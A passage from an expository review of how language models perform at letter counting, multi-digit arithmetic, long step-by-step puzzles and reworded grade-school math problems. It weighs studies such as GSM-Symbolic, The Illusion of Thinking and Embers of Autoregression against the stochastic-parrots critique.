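In SyntaxBench, the drop in accuracy may be mostly due to word length. Its English words averaged 3.2 letters per token, so a six-token word would have about 19 letters. Comparing English words with random strings of the same length gives better evidence. The random strings split into shorter tokens, averaging 1.9 letters, and most models counted their letters more accurately. With four worked examples in the prompt and no reasoning, Qwen3.5-9B got 97% of the random strings right and 79% of the English words. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-2B, did better on English. Overall, the comparison suggests that having more letters in each token makes counting harder. The CharBench correlation with letters per token weakly supports this.

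Hidden letters are only part of the problem, because models also miscount things they receive whole. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, asked seven open models how many items were in a list of 3 to 15 common words. Accuracy ranged from about 30% to 89%. Replacing the words with random strings roughly quadrupled the tokens per item in the longest lists, yet every model counted more accurately, perhaps because the strings were easier to tell apart.

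Boman proposes isolating the effect of tokens by giving a model the same word split into tokens in different ways. He also suggests inserting a correct or deliberately corrupted spelling before the model answers, to see whether the count changes with the spelling.

### What reasoning training changed

Reasoning helps because a model can spell the word before it counts. Once it has written "b-l-u-e-b-e-r-r-y", the letters are in its input as separate tokens, and it can go through them one by one. Woolf found that Claude Sonnet 4 did this in its ordinary answers. In *LLM The Genius Paradox*, Xu and Ma (2025) tested and rejected several popular explanations, including tokenization, that treat counting errors as a built-in result of pretraining. They found that reasoning before answering improved counting more reliably than fine-tuning or worked examples did.

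Models do not always settle on a letter count after spelling a word out. *Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025) prints a model's reasoning about "strawberrry", misspelled with an extra r. The model lists all 11 letters and correctly counts four r's, then raises the possibility that the user meant "strawberry", for which it gives an incorrect count of two. It goes back and forth between the letters it listed and this false count.

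Most mid-sized models now handle short words easily. *SyntaxBench* includes four tasks on words and short strings: measuring length, checking for a letter, finding the longest string in a list and recognizing palindromes. Given four worked examples, models of 27 billion parameters or more scored at least 90% in most cases. With reasoning on, Qwen3.6-27B measured the length of all 400 strings correctly.

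However, reasoning made some results worse. When Larni and colleagues included four examples in the prompt, turning on reasoning lowered the same model's accuracy on palindromes from 95.2% to 88.6%. With no examples, reasoning raised it from 91.9% to 95.5%. Gemma 4 31B did about equally well on these tasks with and without reasoning.

The models almost always failed to find text by its position in a long document. Larni and colleagues gave them documents of 200 to 500 words and asked, for example, for the text between the 1,200th and 1,230th characters. Given four examples, GPT-OSS-20B scored 6.75%, and no other model reached 1%. The English documents averaged 2,128 characters. Numbering that many characters would take thousands of tokens, and the researchers limited each answer, including its reasoning, to 8,192 tokens, so some of the failures may be due to lack of space.

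Few people could do this task in their head either, though a patient person could do it with a pencil. A single line of code does it exactly, and Larni and colleagues recommend using code for such work. A model with access to code still has to use it at the right time. *The "Letter Equity Task Force"* (Language Log, December 2024) describes how ChatGPT badly miscounted the letter e in a conversation that also contained correct Python code for counting it.

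Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of the largest models of 2026, so claims about how well they count letters rest on individual examples.

### Did developers train in the famous answer?

On 28 April 2026, the official ChatGPT account on X announced that the chatbot could "at long last" count the r's in "strawberry". Users replied with "cranberry", which also has three. 9to5Google's *ChatGPT finally knows how many 'R's are in 'strawberry'* reported that ChatGPT repeatedly found only one. A journalist who tried GPT-5.5 for TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass …* (2026) got an answer of two. Neither article reports whether the model reasoned before answering. Both suggest that OpenAI may have fixed the "strawberry" question specifically, but neither gives direct evidence.

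Woolf had suspected the same in 2025, when GPT-5 Chat answered the strawberry question correctly 100 times out of 100 and then often failed on "blueberry". Its usual wrong answer, three, is the right answer for "strawberry", so the model may have learned to associate questions about letters in berry names with that number. The cranberry errors do not fit this idea, since three was the correct count.

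Rabe and colleagues note that the most advanced models answer the original strawberry question correctly, but on 16 November 2025 they collected screenshots of ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini failing on close variants. Gemini failed when they added an extra r to "strawberry" along with a confusing parenthesis, and other examples involved misspellings and a made-up word. They present a second set of screenshots, from 7 January 2026, as evidence that developers trained models explicitly on the strawberry question.

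Screenshots are weak evidence for this. Rabe and colleagues say that the November examples were selected from a few attempts to trip the models up, but not how many attempts succeeded. If a model answers 95% of such questions correctly, someone who tries 20 variants has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one failure. A screenshot also records only one answer from one version of a product, and the next attempt may produce a different answer. Woolf's repeated trials are more convincing because they show how often each answer occurs, although they compare only two words.

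Even a large, reliable gap in accuracy between "strawberry" and similar words would not show that a developer had intervened. Since 2024, many web pages have stated that the word has three r's, and a model could learn the answer from them in ordinary pretraining. Researchers call it contamination when test questions or near copies of them appear in the training data and inflate scores. Distinguishing contamination from a deliberate fix would require access to the training data or an admission by the developer.

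Under either explanation, a correct answer for "strawberry" is now almost worthless as evidence that a model can count letters. The original failure was also unrepresentative. "Strawberry" has three r's and ten letters, the maximum word length in CharBench, where models made more errors on long words and repeated letters. GPT-4o, which still counted two r's in "strawberry" in late September 2024, answered 89% of Uzan and Pinter's letter-counting questions correctly.

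## Arithmetic and long step-by-step procedures

Supporters of the stochastic parrots view have made their most specific prediction about arithmetic. In an appendix to their 2020 paper, Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" and let it continue. They concluded that the problem was "beyond the current capability of GPT-2, and, we would argue, any pure LM". By "pure LM" they meant a system trained only to predict text. As in their octopus example, they thought the task required a connection to something outside language, in this case the world of arithmetic.

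GPT-2 did fail. Four of its five continuations gave a number, and all four numbers (seven, six, ten and five) were wrong. Most continuations drifted into fiction, including one with Elsa and Olaf from the film *Frozen*. A sum written out in words closely resembles story dialogue, so GPT-2 may not have processed it as a question, but that hardly excuses the wrong numbers.

### How the prediction fared

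In May 2020, weeks before Bender and Koller presented their prediction at a conference, OpenAI researchers published results that contradicted it in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3. They gave the model a few solved examples and then asked questions such as "What is 48 plus 76?" Each test had 2,000 random problems, and only exact answers counted.

| Maximum digits per number | Addition | Subtraction |
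|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 80.2% | 94.2% |
| 4 | 25–26% | 25–26% |
| 5 | 9–10% | 9–10% |

The two-digit test drew numbers from 0 to 99, so about 20 of its problems were as simple as three plus five. GPT-3 got all of them right. The original GPT-3 was trained only to predict text, so it was a pure language model in Bender and Koller's sense.

A model could pass the two-digit test by memorizing the answers, since only 10,000 such sums exist. There are a million three-digit sums. When the researchers searched GPT-3's training data for the 2,000 in their test, they found 17. They searched for only two ways of writing a sum, so they may have missed some, but memorization is unlikely to explain GPT-3's three-digit score of 80%. Its wrong answers often came from failing to carry a one, which is a mistake in calculation rather than recall.

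Later models of the same kind do better. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tested four base models, which had been pretrained but not instruction-trained. Two versions of Llama 3 got 100% of simple additions right, OLMo 2 7B got 99% and Gemma 2 9B got 98.5%. Llama 3 often receives a number such as 147 as a single token, which hides the separate digits just as tokens hide letters, but it still added correctly.

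The prediction was therefore wrong. A defender of the stochastic parrots view can give up the premise behind it and say that addition never required a connection to the world, because it is a rule for manipulating digits that a mechanical calculator can follow. That position is reasonable, but it implies that a model's sums, whether correct or wrong, are not evidence about whether it has access to meaning.

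### Multiplication by number of digits

Multiplication is harder because it involves multiplying each digit of one number by each digit of the other. Multiplying two four-digit numbers requires 16 small products, which then have to be added with the right carries. GPT-3 got only 29.2% of two-digit multiplications right.

The best-known study of this weakness is from 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading model. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, found that GPT-4's accuracy fell from 59% on three-digit multiplication to 4% on four-digit multiplication. They also proved that under certain assumptions a wrong answer becomes almost certain as the numbers grow. Suppose a model multiplies one number by each digit of the other and then adds the results perfectly, but has a fixed chance ε of getting each of these partial products wrong. Errors rarely cancel out in the addition, so with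 n partial products and independent errors,

P(correct answer) ≈ (1 − ε)ⁿ

If each partial product has an independent 5% chance of error, the chance of getting them all right is 86% for three partial products, 60% for ten and 8% for fifty. These figures assume that the error rate stays at 5%, and later models have lower error rates. The same calculation applies to people who multiply by hand without checking their work.

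Three studies from 2026 report very different limits, but they allowed the models to do different things and counted different answers as correct.

In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) showed 13 models ten solved examples and told them to give only the final number. They report that most models solve over 90% of three-digit problems this way and that even the leading models cannot solve five-digit problems, but they give no scores for either length. On 1,000 four-digit problems, accuracy ranged from 31.5% for GLM-4.7 to 99.3% for Qwen3.5-397B. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 71.8% and Gemini 3 Flash 96.0%. GPT-5.5 scored 98.5%, but that may be too high because the researchers could not force it to answer immediately and discarded any response that contained written reasoning, which may have removed the harder problems. Even the lowest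 score is far above GPT-4's 4% in 2023.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Patil, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) had models write out their steps. It reports that "frontier models" stay above 50% through eight-digit multiplication and that every model fails at 15 digits. But these frontier models were GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, two small models from 2024. The study also accepted any answer within 0.5% of the right one. The product of two eight-digit numbers has 15 or 16 digits, so an answer could pass with only about the first three correct. The study therefore does not show that any model multiplies eight-digit numbers exactly, or where the best models of 2026 fail.

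Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, measured difficulty by a problem's "load", C, which is the total number of digits multiplied by the number of digits that are not zero. For 47 × 36, C is 4 × 4 = 16. They then fitted a curve to each model's results. For GPT-5.4 with typed numerals, it is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(11.08 − 0.1614 C)))

For numbers without zeros, this gives an accuracy of about 99% when multiplying two three-digit numbers, 68% for two four-digit numbers and under 1% for two five-digit numbers. The corresponding curve for the older GPT-4o gives about 91%, 18% and close to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no errors up to five digits by five and began to make errors only around ten by ten, on problems such as 1,632,178,320 × 5,683,473,970. It also wrote at least ten times as much output as the other models and took over an hour on a set of problems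 that they finished in minutes.

| Study | Written steps | Tools | Where accuracy falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* | No | No | 29.2% at two digits (GPT-3) |
| Baherwani and colleagues | No | Not mentioned | 31.5% to 99.3% at four digits; five digits too hard |
| Patil and colleagues | Required | Not mentioned | Approximate answers: over 50% at eight digits for two small models, 0% at 15 for all seven |
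| Balter and colleagues | Unclear | Unclear | GPT-5.4 between four and five digits; Gemini 3.1 Pro near ten |

Small details of a test can affect scores more than the choice of model. When Baherwani and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-397B on their own machines, it scored 90.6% on multiplication with ten solved examples and 0% with none. Someone who had tested it without examples might have concluded that it could not multiply.

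### Which digits go wrong

*Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) looked for a pattern in the digits that language models get wrong when multiplying. There would be little pattern if models merely produced numbers that look like plausible answers. The study gave five small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, 16,991 multiplication problems with up to three digits by four. The models had to answer directly, without tools.

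The clearest pattern was in Qwen3.5-2B, which got 56.4% of the problems right. When its tens digit was wrong, it still had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct digit 92.7% of the time. Chance would give 44.4%, since only four of the nine possible wrong digits have the same parity as the correct one. If the correct digit was 4, for example, the model was far more likely to write 2 or 6 than 3 or 5. In the two highest columns, most wrong digits were off by one, as they would be after a carrying mistake. The model's wrong answers were also usually close to the correct value, off by 1.1% on average.

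Qwen3.5-2B therefore seems to get part of the answer right and the rest wrong. This fits other evidence that some models represent numbers partly as repeating patterns, which could encode whether a digit is odd or even. But the finding is mostly about one model. The rate was 69.5% for the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B and 67.9% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, while Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-E2B were at chance. Bolton and colleagues suggest that these last two may be so inaccurate that they are close to guessing on the larger problems.

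The test conditions also matter for the argument from errors. Few people can multiply a three-digit number by a four-digit one instantly in their heads, and those who try often get the rough size right but some digits wrong. By the odds formula, such errors are therefore weak evidence about understanding.

### Why written steps help

A transformer processes its input through a fixed number of layers each time it produces a token, however hard the question is. Qwen3-235B, one of the models that Baherwani and colleagues tested, has 94 layers. Each layer can do many operations in parallel, but when every step of a calculation needs the result of the one before, the number of layers limits how many steps the model can do per token.

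Writing out steps gets around this limit. Once the model has written an intermediate result, that result is part of its input, and the model can use it on the next pass through the same 94 layers. If the model writes 1,000 tokens before its answer, it makes 1,000 additional passes:

longest chain of dependent steps ≈ number of layers × number of tokens written

That comes to about 94,000 layer-steps instead of 94. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues formalized this in 2024 in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. They proved that a fixed-depth transformer that writes T intermediate steps can carry out any computation that a circuit of about T simple logic gates can. The proof shows that suitable parameters exist, but training may not find them.

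Writing numbers from left to right also makes arithmetic harder. A model that answers directly has to write the leftmost digit first, although that digit may depend on carries from every column to its right. Children learn to start at the right for this reason. A model can do the same if it writes out the steps, then copies out the answer at the end.

The depth limit does not make multiplication impossible without written steps. The small products don't depend on one another, so a wide enough network can compute them all at once, and computer scientists know how to add them up in a fixed number of layers. Nested calculations such as ((1 + 3) − (15 mod 7)) × 2 are different, because the outer operations have to wait for the inner ones. Baherwani and colleagues also tested problems with five to seven nested operations, again without written steps. These are the scores of five of the models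 that they could force to answer immediately:

| Model | Four-digit multiplication | Nested operations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99.3% | 18.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0% | 51.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 92.0% | 23.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.8% | 45.8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31.5% | 12.4% |

Each model did worse on the nested problems, even though their numbers had at most two digits. This would be expected if the number of dependent steps is the obstacle, but the nested problems also included division and remainders, which may be harder for other reasons.

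The depth limit comes from how the model is built, so a critic can fairly cite it when a model gives a wrong number without writing out its steps. But the limit applies to any network with a fixed number of layers, not only to those trained to predict text, and a model can get around it by writing out its steps one token at a time, which is itself text prediction.

### How small errors add up

Writing more steps also gives a model more chances to make an error. If each step is correct with probability a, and errors are independent, then all N steps are correct with probability aᴺ.

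The Tower of Hanoi is a convenient example. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks, each smaller than the one below. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten disks take 1,023. At 99.9% accuracy per move, the chance of a perfect solution is

0.999¹⁰²³ ≈ 36%

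| Accuracy per move | 5 disks (31 moves) | 8 disks (255 moves) | 10 disks (1,023 moves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 73% | 8% | 0.003% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 77% | 36% |
| 99.99% | 99.7% | 97% | 90% |

A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will solve most five-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzles but almost no ten-disk ones, even though its accuracy per move stays the same.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If some attempts go well throughout and others go badly, perfect solutions will be more common than the formula predicts from the average error rate. A model can also produce more of them by noticing and fixing its mistakes. But it may make more mistakes as its list of moves gets longer, which would make perfect solutions rarer.

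The formula can still show when errors have a cause other than accumulated slips. Patil and colleagues gave models chains of simple operations, each using the result of the one before. GPT-4o mini solved every chain of up to four steps and none of five or more. A steady error rate cannot produce this, because a model that almost never slips in four steps should usually get through five. Patil and colleagues say that each level had 50 problems, but some of their reported scores, such as 17% and 67%, could not come from 50 problems, though they could come from six. Their claim that certain failures reflect a "hard architectural constraint" therefore needs better evidence, particularly since none of the seven models was among the strongest of 2026.

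### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, the most widely discussed study of long procedures. It tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini on four puzzles: solving the Tower of Hanoi, swapping rows of checkers, rearranging stacks of blocks, and getting pairs of people across a river without breaking rules about who could be left together. The researchers could make each puzzle larger without changing its rules, and a simulator checked every move. Using these puzzles let them avoid the contamination that can affect familiar math tests.

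"The Illusion of Thinking" compared some reasoning models with versions that answered without extended reasoning, using puzzles of different sizes. The versions without extended reasoning did as well or better on the smallest puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones, and both scored zero beyond a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models wrote less reasoning instead of more, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi, one of the puzzles, did not noticeably help.

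In his newsletter post *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, Gary Marcus took the paper to confirm his long-standing argument that neural networks generalize poorly. He pointed out that ordinary computer programs solve the Tower of Hanoi easily and that a bright, patient child can learn to. He acknowledged that many people make mistakes with eight disks, but replied that people invented computers to do such things reliably.

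Critics objected that the test confused the models' ability with the limits on their output length. Alex Lawsen made this case in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short reply that contained its own errors and that he later described as a joke. His points still deserve an answer. The number of moves roughly doubles with each added disk, so a complete list eventually exceeds any output limit, and some models wrote that they were stopping because of length. Some of the river puzzles were also impossible. Six or more pairs cannot cross under the rules in a boat that holds three, but the scoring still counted not solving these puzzles as a failure.

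The output limit explains only some of the collapse. The Apple team allowed up to 64,000 tokens. If a move takes about ten tokens, a 13-disk solution needs about 82,000 tokens and exceeds the limit. But a ten-disk solution needs only about 10,000 and should fit, and the models' success rate was already close to zero at that size. Accumulated slips explain the ten-disk failures better. Claude's first mistake in that puzzle often came only around move 100, which would suggest an accuracy of about 99% per move and almost no chance of finishing. However, Claude was nearly perfect with five disks, so its error rate per move must have grown with the size of the puzzle.

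Neither explanation accounts for Claude's failure on the river puzzle. Claude failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves, and typically made an illegal move after about four. The Apple team suggested that larger versions of this puzzle are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few of them in training. They did not test this, but the river puzzle failure is the result in the paper that best supports Marcus. The puzzle also requires searching for a solution, whereas the Tower of Hanoi mostly requires following a known routine, so models may fail at the two for different reasons.

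Lawsen also asked models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reported that they wrote it correctly. This shows that they could state the general procedure, but not that they could carry it out. Together with the Apple results, it suggests a gap between knowing a rule and applying it a thousand times without error. People have this gap too, though probably for different reasons.

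Later work showed that such errors need not accumulate. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues divided the 20-disk puzzle into single moves. They asked a model for each move several times, in separate requests, and accepted an answer once it was far enough ahead of the others. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves correctly. The researchers had supplied the procedure and the software that kept track of the disks, so the result demonstrates reliable execution rather than planning. Still, it means that a language model's failure on a long list of moves does not establish a limit on what people can do with the model.

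### Could a calculator be doing the sums?

Bender has remarked that a firm could route sums to a calculator. This is a fair objection for a commercial chatbot, because the user sees only the answer, many products do use tools for larger calculations, and a correct answer from a calculator would not be evidence about the model.

Researchers can use open-weight models to check whether a language model can add numbers without a calculator. They download the parameters and run the model on their own machines, where they control all the software. If that software doesn't include a calculator, any correct sum has to come from the network.

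The tests in *Modular Arithmetic* meet this condition and used models without instruction training, so they answer both the objection and the 2020 prediction. Qwen3.5-397B scored 90.6% on four-digit multiplication, a much harder task, when run on the researchers' own machines. This is the same kind of evidence, although the model has been through post-training and is not a pure language model. It scored 99.3% through an outside service. Baherwani and colleagues attribute the difference to how the service ran the model, but only the 90.6% score rules out a hidden tool.

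The errors are also evidence that a model isn't using a hidden calculator. A product that sent four-digit multiplications to a calculator would get practically all of them right, but Claude Opus 4.5 got 71.8% right. So a hidden calculator is a serious possibility only for closed models with nearly perfect scores, such as GPT-5.5.

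## Tests that reword a problem or change its details

A model can solve a school math problem without working it out, because its training data may contain the same problem with the solution. Researchers check for this by changing a problem's wording, names, numbers or irrelevant details and seeing whether the model's score changes. If a model works from the structure of a problem, changes that preserve that structure should not affect its score.

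Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, give an example much like this one:

| Version | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday. How many does he have? | 190 |
| New numbers | The same, but with 31 kiwis on Friday and 47 on Saturday | 140 |
| Irrelevant detail | The original, plus the information that five of Sunday's kiwis were rather small | 190 |

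If Oliver picks x kiwis on Friday and y on Saturday, he has x + y + 2x = 3x + y kiwis in every version, whatever their size.

A model can do worse on a changed version of a problem for several reasons. Contamination may have inflated its score on the original. An added sentence may distract the model or make the question ambiguous, and new numbers may make the arithmetic harder. A lower score therefore does not by itself show that the model was matching patterns instead of reasoning.

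### GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh and his co-authors, most of them at Apple, started from GSM8K, a public set of more than 8,000 grade-school math problems that developers often use to compare models. They turned 100 of the problems into templates with slots for names and numbers and generated 50 versions of each. They tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 problems. Every prompt included eight solved examples and an instruction to work step by step.

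The team also made harder versions, which need one or two extra pieces of relevant information, and versions with an irrelevant statement that looks as if it might matter. These are the average scores of six of the models, in percent:

| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | One more relevant clause | Two more relevant clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
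| Gemma2-27B | 92.0 | 88.3 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 81.1 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

(The published results need some caution. In five cases, a base model and its instruction-trained version have identical averages and spreads on the new names and numbers, so some rows may contain copying errors.)

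Most of these models scored a few points lower when the names and numbers were changed. Scores also varied between the 50 sets of problems, and Phi-3.5-mini's best and worst scores were about 15 points apart. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers.

Adding irrelevant clauses lowered accuracy far more. In one problem, both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted five kiwis that were merely described as small, and answered 185 instead of 190. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesized that current language models cannot do genuine logical reasoning and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data.

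Gary Marcus quickly took up the study. In *LLMs don't do formal reasoning*, published in October 2024, he called the result with irrelevant clauses particularly damning. He anticipated the reply that these were just isolated errors, writing in a passage quoted by the website Mind Matters that the patterns in this and other studies were "too broad and systematic for that". This argument from errors is better than one based on a single silly answer, because it rests on thousands of problems and a comparison. People still commonly cite the 2024 paper, according to *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a LessWrong post about the frontier models of 2026.

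### Are the drops real?

The loss from new names and numbers is less certain than it looks, because the score on the originals comes from only 100 problems. If a model's true accuracy is p, chance alone typically moves its score on n problems by about

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For o1-preview, which got 96 of the 100 originals right, this is about two percentage points. Its score fell by 3.3 points on the new versions, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

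In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) argued that Mirzadeh's team had used the wrong significance test, one that treats the score on the original problems as exact. Mirzadeh and colleagues later conceded that the results would not be statistically significant under their critics' assumptions.

The spread between sets is also about what chance would produce. Phi-3.5-mini averaged 82.1%. If it had that chance of solving each problem independently, its scores on sets of 100 would have a standard deviation of about 3.8 points. The measured standard deviation was 3.4.

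Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that a system that has understood a problem does not solve it by chance. If it can solve the problem about Oliver, it should always solve the same problem about someone else, and the models did not always do so. This is a fair point, because the researchers had set nearly all the models to choose the most probable token at every step. An unchanged prompt should then get the same answer, so the new name must have made the difference. But the researchers also assumed, without testing any children, that a schoolchild's answers would hardly vary.

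Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the 25 models. They used a statistical model that gives each problem its own level of difficulty:

log-odds of a correct answer = ease of the problem + b × (1 if reworded, 0 if original) + c × γ

Here γ measures the size of the numbers in the problem as the sum of their base-10 logarithms, which is about 3.4 for Oliver's 44 and 58 and about 5.4 for 440 and 580. Without the last term, rewording made a significant difference for only eight of the 20 models.

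The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range did not increase significantly. Once Długosz and colleagues accounted for this, the difference was no longer significant for four of the eight models. When they had the models write a short program and then ran it, larger numbers no longer significantly hurt performance.

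A test based on 100 problems can easily miss a small difference, so a difference that is not statistically significant may still exist. Długosz and colleagues found no explanation for the results of Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B except that the models were reproducing patterns from their training data. Still, the study gives good reason not to generalize from the average drop to all language models.

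Contamination could explain much of what remains, since GSM8K is public and popular. In that case the score on the new versions is the better measure of ability, and GPT-4o scored 94.9% on them. It could not have remembered the answers, because a program had just generated the problems. It might have learned a solution pattern from similar problems and filled in the new numbers, as Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect. But children also learn to solve word problems from similar examples, so using a learned pattern does not by itself distinguish the models from people.

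### Distraction and ambiguity

The statistical objections do not apply to tests that add irrelevant clauses, because a loss of 32 points, as with GPT-4o, is far too large to be chance. The extra length does not explain the loss either. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) padded the problems with neutral clauses that contain no digits, and accuracy fell by at most 1.6 percentage points. The loss therefore seems to come from the content of the irrelevant clauses.

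Some of the clauses are confusing, however. In one problem, Liam buys school supplies, and the question is how much he should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The prices in the problem are current, so he owes $291. The o1-preview model took off 10% and answered $261.90. That answer is wrong, but "assuming" usually introduces something the solver is supposed to use.

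Another problem asks how much more ten loaves of bread cost than ten muffins, "if we plan to donate" some of each. The expected answer is $60, but both o1 models left out the donated items and got $39. A person might also wonder why the question mentions the donation, since people normally assume that a question includes only what matters. This doesn't excuse the mistake in the kiwi problem, because small kiwis still count toward the total.

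One experiment counts against ambiguity as the main explanation. Mirzadeh and colleagues replaced the eight solved examples with problems that also contained irrelevant clauses, each with a solution that ignored the clause. This should have made it clear that the models were meant to ignore such clauses. But Llama 3 8B did no better, and a Phi-3 model scored slightly lower. Both models are small, so the result may not apply to GPT-4o or o1-preview.

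The study most needs a human control group. The researchers did not give the same problems to schoolchildren, so it is unclear how many would have subtracted the small kiwis. Without that number, one cannot assign a value to P(E | understanding) in the odds formula for the argument from errors.

### Errors predicted from text prediction

GSM-Symbolic shows that models are sensitive to details that should not matter, but it does not establish why. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested the text-prediction explanation more directly. Autoregression here means predicting the next word from the words before it. McCoy had also led the 2019 study that found that BERT relied on word overlap.

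McCoy and colleagues reasoned that a system trained mainly to predict internet text would do better when the correct answer is probable text, even in tasks where probability is irrelevant. They also predicted that it would do better at common tasks than at equally simple rare ones, and that the probability of the input would matter less than the probability of the answer.

A shift cipher is a good test because the same rule works for every message, regardless of its meaning. Encoding a message means moving each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and decoding means moving each letter back. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!".

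GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?", but only 13% when it was an improbable string of words, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

Bayes' rule explains why text prediction should have this effect:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well a possible answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how likely that answer is as a piece of text. If the model decoded every letter with certainty, only the correct answer would fit and the second factor would be irrelevant. But suppose the decoding is slightly uncertain, and "owl" fits the code 20 times as well as "own". If "own" is 100 times as likely at that point in the sentence, it ends up five times as probable as "owl" overall.

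GPT-4 made this kind of mistake. Given an encoded sentence about people building "a bridge of their owl", it decoded "owl" as "own". It also turned "collaborate with otters" into "collaborate with others". On a set of sentences altered in this way, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the more likely word more often than the correct one.

The same pattern appeared in other tasks. These are GPT-4's results:

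| Task | Likely answer or common task | Unlikely answer or rare task |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a message with a shift of 13 | 51% | 13% |
| Put a reversed list of words back in order | 97% | 53% |
| Translate Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Sort words alphabetically, or in reverse | 80% | 32% |
| Compute (9/5)x + 32, or (7/5)x + 31 | 33% | 0% |

The first formula in the last row converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so it appears often on the web, while the other has no special use.

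McCoy and colleagues estimated that alphabetical order is about 150 times as common in internet text as reverse alphabetical order. For numbers, ascending and descending order are about equally common. GPT-4 scored 82% when sorting numbers in ascending order and 80% in descending order, so reversing the order does not in itself make sorting much harder for it.

Tokenization, which hides the letters within words from the model, does not explain these results either, because GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of 1,000 single-token words correctly in a separate test. Contamination may have contributed to the cipher result, because the ordinary sentences came from a news site that could have been in GPT-4's training data. But it does not explain why GPT-4 was better at counting to 100, a number that appears more often in text, than to 59.

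McCoy and colleagues also found that the form of a question greatly affected GPT-4's accuracy. It multiplied 46% of pairs of three-digit numbers correctly when the numbers were written in digits, but only 17% when they were written in words with alternating capitals ("tWo HuNdReD"). It was also better at the temperature formula when the prompt mentioned Celsius and Fahrenheit, and even an opening sentence with no useful information raised its score.

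These results strongly support one premise of the argument from errors, that at least some errors happen because models predict text. The researchers predicted which answers would be hard before testing the models, and if the errors came from a general lack of ability, we would not expect counting to 59 to be harder for them than counting to 100.

McCoy and colleagues argued only that some versions of a task are harder for models than others, not that models are unable to do the tasks. They used short prompts without step-by-step reasoning. They concluded that researchers should treat language models as a distinct kind of system and not test them as if they were people.

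The comparison with people is also less clear than it seems, because someone decoding in a hurry will guess the end of a word from the sentence, and will probably write "own" as well. McCoy and colleagues suggest that someone who can decode one message could be expected to decode any other equally well, but this describes a person who carefully shifts every letter. Relying on what is likely is reasonable when the evidence is uncertain, but it is odd that GPT-4 was so uncertain about a task with a simple, exact rule.

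### The same tests on a reasoning model

A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, whose reasoning training might have removed the effects of text prediction.

On the shift cipher, o1-preview scored much higher than GPT-4, getting 92% of the most probable sentences right and 47% of the least probable. The influence of probability on this task did not shrink in absolute terms, since the gap was 45 percentage points for o1-preview and 38 for GPT-4. It did shrink as a ratio, because GPT-4 was about four times as accurate on the most probable sentences as on the least probable, while o1-preview was about twice as accurate.

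The difference in performance between common and rare tasks shrank more clearly. On the original tests, o1-preview did about equally well on both. For example, it formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters, the rarer task, with 99.9%.

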